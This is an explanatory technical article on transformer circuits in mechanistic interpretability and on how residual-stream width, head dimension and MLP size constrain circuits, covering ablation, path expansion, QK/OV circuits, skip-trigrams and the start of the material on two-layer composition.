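# Circuits in transformers and the effect of model width

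## What a circuit is, what width is, and how one could affect the other

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns text into vectors, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts what comes next. The millions or billions of numbers that govern this process are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a model makes a given prediction. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and its researchers usually explain models in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph (the diagram of which calculation feeds which) that carries out one identifiable computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

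Width is the length of the vectors passed between layers. Engineers set it before training starts. A model with more room in its vectors might form different circuits, or tidier ones. Whether it does depends a good deal on how "circuit" and "width" are defined, since the literature uses both words in several ways.

### The parts of a transformer

A competent model continues the unfinished sentence "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", not "has". This test item from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, is enough to show what each part of a transformer contributes.

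The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The model looks up a learned vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. Most of the remaining computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are grids of learned numbers. Each multiplication gives a new vector, possibly of a different length.

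Each of the five positions keeps one running vector all the way through the network. This is the residual stream. A transformer layer has two halves, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer, and neither half ever replaces the stream. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so that after layer *i*

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where *a* is the output of the attention heads and *m* the output of the MLP layer. Halfway through the network, the stream at "cars" is therefore the original vector for "cars" plus everything that earlier components have written at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

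Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At "cars", a head can read from the position of "secretaries" and add to the stream a vector that marks the subject as plural. The head's query and key weights determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output weights determine what it writes. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so at "cars" it can use information about "secretaries" only if a head has already written that information to the stream at "cars". The MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. It then applies a non-linear function to each number (the simplest sets negative values to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into a score,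 or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model gets the agreement right when the logit of "have" is higher than that of "has".

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, shows this division of labour clearly. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it gives higher probability to two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that a few heads carry the "32" to the end of the sentence and a run of late MLP layers does the comparison. Two of these layers raise the scores of only the years after the start year.

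### Where the idea of a circuit comes from

The term "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in a vector space. Their glossary defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are neurons or directions, with edges only between nodes in adjacent layers.

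Their simplest case is a neuron that detects curves, using input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. Detectors of a similar orientation excite it, detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it, and the positive weights are arranged spatially in the shape of the curve. A larger circuit, four layers deep, processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads on separate paths and then merges them. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and got a close imitation of the learned one. This is a demanding test, and researchers have applied it to few later circuits.

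Circuits in transformers needed a different kind of edge. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so an edge can join any component to any later one. For example, a head in layer 2 can feed directly into the MLP in layer 9. Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra of these connections in models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They used attention heads as the nodes, and noted that this was coarser than the definition in *Zoom In*. Their circuit consists of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour and asked which components it needs, whereas Olah and colleagues had started from features and weights and read an algorithm off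 them. A circuit found by starting from a behaviour depends on the choice of test sentences and the method of scoring them. Most circuit work on language models has followed this approach.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow takes one dataset and returns one circuit, and so relies on the unstated assumption that the model solves the task by a single mechanism. If the model uses two, the workflow cannot show it. This is a problem for anyone asking whether width changes which mechanism a model uses.

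### Ablation and faithfulness

To test whether a subgraph really does the work, researchers switch off everything else. Ablation means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value, either zero or the component's average output over many sentences. Wang and colleagues preferred the average, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual level of an output. Faithfulness then measures how much of the behaviour survives. With *m* as the score, *C* as the circuit, *M* as the full model and ∅ as the model with everything ablated,

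$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In the secretaries example, *m* could be the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". If the full model scored 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3 (invented numbers), faithfulness would be 0.75. The ideal score is 1. The reverse test, completeness, ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, and its ideal score is 0.

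Hanna and colleagues ran a version of both. They fed everything outside their circuit a sentence whose start year ended in 01, and the model kept 89.5% of its original score. When they instead fed that sentence to the circuit and the original sentence to everything else, the score fell below zero, which means the model gave the wrong years more probability than the right ones.

A high faithfulness score has to be reported with details of the test, because the score can depend on what the test keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the edges that a search method had selected with keeping every outgoing edge of any node that those edges start from. The second, looser test inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Faithfulness alone also cannot rule out a second circuit that does the same job. Wang and colleagues give the example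 of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. Finding one of them gives a perfect faithfulness score, and only the completeness test shows that the other exists.

### How the choice of nodes changes the circuit

GPT-2 small has 156 nodes if each head and each whole MLP layer counts as one. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) splits each head into four nodes (query, key, value and output), which gives Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, more than 79,000 edges. Counting each MLP neuron as a node gives between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes in the models of two to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Nodes can also be learned features. Researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's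 vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and treat those directions as nodes.

The number of nodes in a circuit depends partly on the model and partly on how researchers choose to divide it up. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small research model, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 learned features to explain most of the model's performance, but around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced much of this gap to where the measurements were taken, so it was weaker evidence against using neurons as the unit than it had seemed. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before that matrix, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and got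 circuits about 100 times smaller for the same behaviour in the same model. With a better method of scoring neurons, about 200 of them gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with learned features.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller group, with just six neurons spread over six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Those layers hold 86,016 neurons. Keeping only the six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, left most predictions almost unchanged. But groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of test prompts.

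Li and Subramani argue that the usual criteria for circuits, necessity (removing the circuit harms the behaviour) and sufficiency (the circuit alone preserves it), are too weak to show that two circuits carry out distinct computations. They add consistency, meaning that mostly the same nodes appear from one example of a task to the next, and specificity, meaning that the circuit differs from those of unrelated tasks. Across six tasks and five models, circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent, with a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit drawn from a common set under one search method. But they were barely specific, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but inconsistent, with a common share of just 3.9%. A more serious problem is that two search methods applied to the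 same task agreed less (an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than one method applied to two different tasks (0.56).

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges and looked specialised. But edges found only for one group also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests did detect it. So two lists of nodes can differ even when the computation is the same. Showing that a wider model uses a distinct circuit therefore requires an intervention that distinguishes the two circuits.

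### Four quantities called width

The word "width" is also ambiguous. It can mean the dimension of the residual stream, the dimension of a single attention head, the number of neurons in an MLP layer, or the size of a learned feature dictionary.

| | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (d_model) | 512 | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| Head dimension (d_head) | 64 | 128 | 128 |
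| Neurons per MLP layer | 2,048 | 14,336 | 49,152 |
| Feature dictionary | 32,768 | 32,768 | – |
| Layers | 6 | 32 | 96 |

The word "width" on its own is best kept for the width of the residual stream. The head dimension is the number of dimensions in which a head reads and writes, and it grows more slowly than the stream. GPT-3's stream is 24 times as wide as Pythia-70M's, but its head dimension is only twice as large. The number of neurons in each layer is usually about four times the width of the stream.

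The dictionary's size is a property of the researcher's tool rather than of the model. Marks and colleagues used a dictionary 64 times as large as the stream for Pythia-70M, while Arora and colleagues used one only 8 times as large as the stream for Llama, yet the two dictionaries are the same size. Enlarging a dictionary can change the circuit a researcher draws without changing the model's weights.

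The three quantities inside the model also depend on one another. In the standard design, the heads in a layer split the stream's width, so d_head equals d_model divided by the number of heads. Doubling the stream's width therefore requires doubling either the number of heads or the dimension of each, and designers normally double the number of neurons as well.

### Three ways width could matter

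Width could determine whether a circuit is possible. At "cars", the stream has to hold the current word, its position, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whatever else later layers need, and a vector with very few dimensions cannot represent all of this separately. Each head has a tighter limit, since any information it moves from "secretaries" has to pass through d_head dimensions. Whether a circuit is possible at a given width is a question about all possible settings of the weights, so it can be studied with mathematical proof.

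Where several circuits are possible, width could change which one training produces. After "The secretaries near the cars", a circuit that finds the subject and one that copies the number of the nearest noun would both predict a plural verb, because both nouns are plural. After "The secretaries near the car", the first would predict a plural verb and the second a singular one. A residual stream may have room for either circuit, and training may produce one or a mixture, so a proof that a width allows a circuit does not guarantee that training at that width will find it. Marks and colleagues found a mixture in Pythia-70M for the related sentence "The athlete that the managers like", where one pathway promotes verbs matching the subject's number in a generic way and another first moves the number to the end of the intervening clause.

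Alternatively, width could leave the algorithm unchanged but alter the circuit's size and its separation from other circuits. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Components therefore have to share dimensions (superposition), which causes interference. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do little except erase what earlier ones wrote. With more dimensions, a model might need less of this erasing, and a researcher might be able to ablate one circuit without damaging others. But a wider model might equally fill the extra dimensions with duplicate components. The six neurons in the "an" group already behave as if they were redundant, since removing any one of them has almost no effect.

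Comparing existing models seldom separates these possibilities, because developers usually increase depth and width together. In the Pythia family, the 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers and a width of 512, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and a width of 2,048. If a circuit differs between the two, the cause may be the extra layers, which give later heads more chances to build on earlier ones. Some pairs in the family have the same depth, such as the 410-million and 1.4-billion models, which both have 24 layers but have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Both also have 16 heads per layer, so the head dimension doubles from 64 to 128, and the number of neurons in each MLP layer doubles from 4,096 to 8,192. Changing only the residual stream's width requires training models for the purpose, setting the weights by hand, or proving a result that holds for all possible weights.

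## How each weight matrix contributes to the residual stream

A transformer without MLP layers consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, and multiplying by two matrices in succession is equivalent to multiplying by their product. Elhage and colleagues used this to trace how each weight matrix in such a model affects its predictions. The zero-layer and one-layer models show which of these products are limited by the width of the residual stream and which depend on the head dimension instead.

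### A model with no layers

The smallest possible transformer has only two matrices. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and each column holds the d_model numbers with which that token enters the stream. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token and turns the stream vector into logits. If *t* is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the current token's place in the vocabulary, then

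$$\text{logits} = W_U W_E\, t$$

The product $W_U W_E$ has a row and a column for every token. The entry in column *a* and row *b* is the score that *b* gets when *a* is the current token. A model with only these two matrices moves no information between positions, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, which record how often one token directly follows another.

The same direct path term appears in every larger transformer, because the embedding of the current token stays in the residual stream to the end. In these models, it often covers pairs that no general grammar rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Despite its name, the unembedding matrix should not be the inverse of the embedding matrix, because the direct path would then predict that every token repeats itself.

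### A sum without preferred axes

The final stream vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the output of every component. Multiplying this sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so the logits split into one contribution per component. Likewise, a later component that reads the stream through input weights $W_I$ receives a separate contribution from each earlier component. If the earlier component writes through output weights $W_O$, the product $W_I W_O$ describes the direct connection between the two. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The model doesn't store them, but they exist between any two layers, however far apart. A product close to zero means that the earlier component's output has little direct effect on the later one.

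The individual coordinates of the stream have no special role in this arithmetic, so they mean nothing by themselves. If we multiply $W_E$ and every output matrix by a rotation *R*, and every input matrix and $W_U$ by the reverse rotation, the numbers in the stream change. But *R* and its reverse cancel in every product, so the virtual weights and the logits stay the same. An individual neuron in an MLP layer may still mean something, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Width is the number of independent directions in the stream, and a model can use any of them.

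This symmetry does not fully hold in trained models, where some coordinates of the stream behave differently from the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate and so introduces preferred axes that the architecture lacks.

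Not every recent design keeps the plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a method from the Kimi Team in which each layer reads a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. The weights depend partly on those outputs, so they change from one text to the next. Each earlier layer's contribution is still a separate term, but a fixed product of two matrices no longer fully describes the connection between two layers.

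### What one head reads and writes

Most descriptions of attention treat the heads of a layer as a block. Each head produces a short vector of d_head numbers, the model stacks these vectors into one long vector, and a large output matrix multiplies the stack. Cutting that matrix into one vertical slice per head shows that the stacking changes nothing. With $z^1, z^2, \dots$ as the short vectors,

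$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ z^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 z^1 + W_O^2 z^2 + \cdots$$

Each head therefore works independently of the others in its layer and adds its own result to the stream. Engineers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

Write $x_j$ for the stream vector at position *j*, and $A_{ij}$ for the share of its attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. A head then does three things:

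1. It computes a value vector at every position, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. It mixes the value vectors according to the attention pattern, $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. It writes the mixture back to the stream, $h_i = W_O z_i$.

Substituting each line into the next gives

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \qquad\text{or, for all positions at once,}\qquad h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$$

The symbol ⊗ joins two matrices that act on different dimensions of the data. *A* mixes vectors across positions, weighting every component of a vector equally, and $W_O W_V$ applies the same transformation to the vector at each position.

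The attention pattern comes from the query and key weights. Position *i* has a query $W_Q x_i$, position *j* has a key $W_K x_j$, and the dot product of the two is the attention score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so that each position's shares add up to 1. With the stream vectors as the columns of *x*,

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

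where each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. As *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* points out, Elhage and colleagues leave out the constant by which real models scale the scores. This does no harm, since the query weights can absorb it.

The four matrices of a head thus appear only in two pairs. $W_Q^T W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends. The separate matrices are not unique, because rotating a head's queries and keys together gives a head that behaves identically. Comparing the raw query weights of two models is therefore uninformative, whether or not the models have the same width. The rotation example comes from the solutions to a set of exercises that the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability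 papers, published with the paper.

### Multiplying out one layer

A one-layer attention-only model embeds the tokens, adds the output of its heads and unembeds the result. As a product with one factor per stage,

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\cdot\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_O^h W_V^h\Big)\cdot(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

where Id is the identity, which leaves its side of the data unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets turns the product into a sum:

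$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)$$

This is path expansion, in which each term corresponds to one route from input to output. The first term is the direct path, which gives the same bigram table as in the model with no layers. Each of the other terms is a path through one attention head.

Multiplying in the embedding and unembedding turns each head's OV circuit into a table over the vocabulary, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. Its entries give the change in each output token's logit when the head attends fully to a given source token. The QK circuit likewise becomes a table, $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, which gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens (leaving position aside). Elhage and colleagues justify reading the two tables separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all the attention patterns,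 then run it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all of the model's non-linearity lies in how the patterns are computed.

### Four tokens and one head

A vocabulary of four tokens is small enough to write everything down. Call the tokens A, B, C and D (this A has nothing to do with the attention pattern), and give the stream four dimensions, with each token on its own perpendicular axis. $W_E$ and $W_U$ are then both the 4 by 4 identity matrix. The model has one head of dimension 1. Its value weights read the A axis, and its output weights write 2 on the B axis:

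$$W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_U W_O W_V W_E = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The columns are source tokens and the rows are output tokens, both in the order A, B, C, D. The only nonzero entry is the 2 in column A, row B, so the head adds 2 to the logit of B when it attends fully to an A and nothing when it attends only to other tokens.

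The head's attention depends on the QK table. Suppose that a C attending to an A scores 3 and every other pair scores 0. In the text "A D C", the head at the final C gives the A a share of $e^3/(e^3 + 1 + 1)$, or about 0.91, of its attention, and so adds 1.82 to the logit of B. The direct path is the identity matrix, which adds 1 to the logit of C. The logits of A, B, C and D are then 0, 1.82, 1 and 0, and the model predicts B with a probability of 57%.

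Two variations show how the softmax complicates this. In "A C D", the final D gives every token the same score, but the attention weights still have to add up to 1. The head therefore attends equally to all three tokens and adds 0.67 to the logit of B, even though no token matches its query. Elhage and colleagues saw that heads in trained models often avoid this by attending to a default token whose value vector is small. In "A A D C", a second A raises the addition to the logit of B only from 1.82 to 1.91, because the two A's share the same attention.

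### Skip-trigrams

The head in this example acts on a three-token pattern in which A appears somewhere earlier, C is the current token and B comes next. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, and describe a one-layer attention-only model as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models, one per head. They found many skip-trigrams by looking for large entries in the tables of trained models. For instance, when "Israel" appears earlier in a text and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset".

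The skip-trigram description is a little too simple mathematically, because tokens compete for attention. A head can attend to one token whenever that token is present, and to a second only when the first is missing. Its output then depends on the combination of earlier tokens, which no sum of fixed skip-trigram scores can reproduce. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the role of the softmax in a footnote but do not develop it. Skip-trigrams are still a good first description if readers do not treat the table entries as fixed amounts.

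The two tables also predict a specific kind of mistake. English has both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that helps with both must attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and then raise both "mind" and "bay". But its OV circuit receives only the source token, "keep", and not the current token, so the head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained models, and suspect that the benefit of the correct predictions outweighs the harm from the errors.

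A second head would fix this, because one head could handle "in" and the other "at". The direct path can also help by lowering the logit for "bay" after every "in". A larger head dimension would not fix the problem, which comes from the separation between the QK and OV circuits and occurs in a head of any size. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* discusses the general case, in which a model has more skip-trigrams with the same source token than it has heads and may have to spread them over several heads at once. In the standard design, adding heads of the same size requires a wider residual stream, so width matters here because it limits the number of heads.

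### Testing whether a head copies

Most heads in the one-layer models appeared to use much of their capacity for copying, or raising the probability of tokens that have already occurred. Some of this copying is indirect. A tokenizer may have a single token for "Ralph" preceded by a space, but split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and predict "alph".

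With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized copying with a number based on the table's eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix *M* is a vector *v* that *M* only rescales, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where λ is the eigenvalue. If *M* is an OV table and λ is positive, then *v* represents a weighted group of tokens that raises its own logits, such as a set of plural words. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as copying, which matched what the researchers saw when they read through the tables.

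The four-token head does not copy, and its eigenvalues are all zero. If its 2 were in row A instead of row B, token A would raise its own logit and one eigenvalue would be 2.

The test can fail, however, because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular to one another. An invented table for two tokens shows how:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

The example matrix has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its top left entry is negative, so the first token lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the statistic as strong evidence rather than proof. They also checked the diagonals directly and found that the entries tended strongly to be positive. Their count of 10 copying heads out of 12 is probably about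 right for that model, though it depends on the threshold and on a definition of copying that they admit they could not make precise. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense rather than whole tokens.

### Layer normalisation

All of these equations omit layer normalisation, which nearly every transformer performs. Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues observed that every step except the division is the same for every input, so the neighbouring matrices can absorb those steps. For example, subtracting the average removes one direction from the stream.

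The division is the exception, because the standard deviation changes from one vector to the next. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable weight on every path that passes through that normalisation. This weight changes a path's strength but not its direction. But paths through different layers have different weights, which makes them hard to compare.

Researchers usually record the standard deviation from a normal run and hold it fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this introduces. For each head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream vector, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Estimates that used a fixed standard deviation missed this true effect by 49% of its size on average. The path terms still add up to the right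 logits, but a single term can be a poor estimate of how the logits would change without that head.

Baroni and colleagues then eliminated the error by replacing the normalisations in GPT-2 small one at a time with division by a constant, training the model briefly after each replacement. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by less than 0.1. The increase was even smaller for the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Path expansion can therefore be exact in models of realistic size if they are first retrained in this way.

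### Which limits depend on width

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs span. The rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed its narrowest intermediate dimension, so width limits rank. Most of the models in the paper had 12 heads of dimension 64, and one had 32 heads of dimension 128.

| Product | What it determines | Rank is at most | 12 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
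| $W_U W_E$ | Next-token scores from the current token alone | d_model | 768 | 4,096 |
| $W_O W_V$ | What one head moves | d_head | 64 | 128 |
| $W_Q^T W_K$ | Where one head attends | d_head | 64 | 128 |
| All $W_O$ of a layer, side by side | What the layer's heads can write together | heads × d_head | 768 | 4,096 |

The width of the stream limits which bigram tables the model can represent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768, the table's 2.5 billion entries are all computed from about 77 million weights, so the model cannot set them independently. It has to learn the best table it can with rank at most 768, and getting some entries right will make others wrong. This problem does not arise in the four-token example, where the stream has as many dimensions as there are tokens. A later section represents the same four tokens in two dimensions.

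*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports such a side effect in a trained one-layer transformer with a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no layer normalisation. The model could complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the last "E" follows the token "IN". But the largest entry for "IN" in its direct-path table was for "utions", a token that never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever this entry affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse, but this was rare because other paths nearly always outweighed it. Turner and colleagues argue that there would have been no reason for training to make this entry large if each entry could have been set separately, and the rank limit is the obvious explanation.

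Turner and colleagues also expanded the whole model, including its MLP layer, into about 331 million virtual weights, roughly 100 times the number of its actual parameters. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing the smallest ones worked far less well, so the size of a virtual weight is an unreliable guide to its importance. Reading circuits directly from weights can therefore mislead, especially when comparing widths, since a narrower model may show more large but useless connections without computing anything different. They studied only one width, so their results do not show how quickly such errors shrink as the residual stream widens.

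The OV and QK circuits have a tighter limit, set by the head's dimension rather than the stream's width. The four-token head has dimension 1, so every column of its OV table must be a multiple of the same column. Suppose it should also add 2 to the logit of D when it attends to a C. It would need to read both A and C and write to both B and D, so attending to an A would also raise the logit of D, and attending to a C would also raise the logit of B. A head of dimension 2 could keep the two rules separate, but widening the stream to 400 dimensions would not help if the head's dimension stayed at 1.

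Width affects how easily heads can write to the stream without interfering with one another. Two heads whose subspaces share no directions cannot interfere, and Elhage and colleagues expected this separation to be easy because a head typically uses between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's dimensions. If heads wrote to random subspaces, an average of d_head / d_model of one head's output, measured by squared length, would fall into another's subspace. For the models in the earlier table, this fraction is 1/8 in Pythia-70M and 1/96 in GPT-3. Trained heads' subspaces are not random, so these fractions are only a baseline.

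A pair of heads is an easy case, but all the heads in a single layer can together write to every dimension of the stream, as the last row of the table of ranks shows (12 × 64 = 768 and 32 × 128 = 4,096). Even without MLP layers, a second layer of heads can have private dimensions only if the first layer leaves some dimensions unused.

### Crowding and erasing in the stream

Elhage and colleagues describe the dimensions of the residual stream as memory or bandwidth. Information that a component writes to the stream stays there for all later layers unless another component removes it. In models with wide streams, the token embeddings and the unembedding are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves a good deal of room for other components.

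Elhage and colleagues counted 100 neurons per residual stream dimension in the first half of a 50-layer model, because each of the 25 MLP layers has four neurons per dimension. About as many neurons read from the stream afterwards, so Elhage and colleagues expected its bandwidth to be in very high demand.

This count is a rough measure of demand, because many neurons are inactive on any given token and several may write nearly the same thing. Designers usually keep the factor of four between neurons per layer and residual dimensions when they widen a model, so the ratio of total neurons to dimensions depends only on depth. Halfway through Pythia-70M there are 12 neurons per dimension, and halfway through GPT-3 there are 192, so the wider model is more crowded by this measure. Widening the stream reduces crowding only if the amount of information it needs to hold grows more slowly than the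 number of neurons, which we can't determine by counting neurons.

If space is scarce, a model might benefit from clearing out information it no longer needs. Elhage and colleagues called this "memory management" and saw two kinds of hints of it. Some neurons have output weights that point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract whatever they detect. Some heads attend mostly to the current token and have OV circuits with large negative eigenvalues, which would have the same effect. Both could also delete information only under certain conditions.

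*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) gives firmer evidence. The researchers studied a four-layer model of width 512 and tracked how much of each component's output remained in the stream through later layers. The output of one head in the first layer stayed almost intact through the second layer. In the third, six of the eight heads removed about 91% of it by writing its negative. To check that these six were responding to the first head, the researchers kept its output from reaching their value weights. After the third layer's heads had run, 91% of the output remained, compared with 12% in a normal run.

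Erasing of this kind misleads anyone who reads path terms one at a time. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head's direct path to the logits seems to favour "bottom" over "top". But the path gives the same apparent support when the head receives unrelated text, and the erasing heads cancel most of it. Janiak and colleagues examined one head in one model and established that erasing happens. Testing whether scarce dimensions cause it would require training the same model at several widths.

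Models may also reduce the influence of old information without erasing it. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the length of the stream vector grows exponentially through the layers of several language models. Layer normalisation divides the vector by roughly its length, so an early output makes up a smaller and smaller part of each layer's input, even if no layer removes it.

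### Where path expansion stops

Elhage and colleagues call the absence of MLP layers a major weakness of their work. These layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Path expansion still works up to a neuron's input. The product of the neuron's input weights with $W_E$ shows which current tokens excite it, and including a head's OV circuit shows which attended tokens do. Path expansion also works from the output of the last MLP layer to the logits. No single product can cover the whole path, however, because the neuron's activation function is non-linear. Researchers therefore have to work out what each neuron responds to, and Elhage and colleagues had little success with that.

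The models were also very small, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claims only a limited understanding of even the one-layer ones. It compares this to having a large database in which you can look up any entry but can't hold all of it in mind. In a model with a second attention layer, heads can use what the first layer's heads wrote (composition). This adds a new kind of term, so skip-trigrams no longer describe everything the model can do.

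## The induction circuit in two-layer transformers

Second-layer heads can read the output of first-layer heads as well as the token embeddings. Without this composition, a two-layer model would amount to a one-layer model with extra heads. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use composition mainly to continue text that has appeared before.

### Three kinds of composition

Each second-layer head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value weights, so it can use a first-layer head's output in three ways. Query composition and key composition change where the second-layer head attends, while value composition changes what information it moves.

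Value composition appears in the path expansion of the logits. With $W_{OV}$ as shorthand for $W_O W_V$, a two-layer attention-only model expands to

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E + \sum_{h_1, h_2} (A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$$

where *h* runs over the heads of both layers, $h_1$ over the first layer and $h_2$ over the second. Only the last sum is new. Elhage and colleagues call each pair in it a virtual attention head, because the pair has its own attention pattern and its own OV circuit. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head moves information forward by two tokens. A model with 12 heads per layer has 24 real heads and 144 virtual ones, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues speculated that larger models use virtual heads for jobs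 too small to justify a whole head, such as passing on the tense of a text. But a virtual head still only moves information from one position to another, as an ordinary head does.
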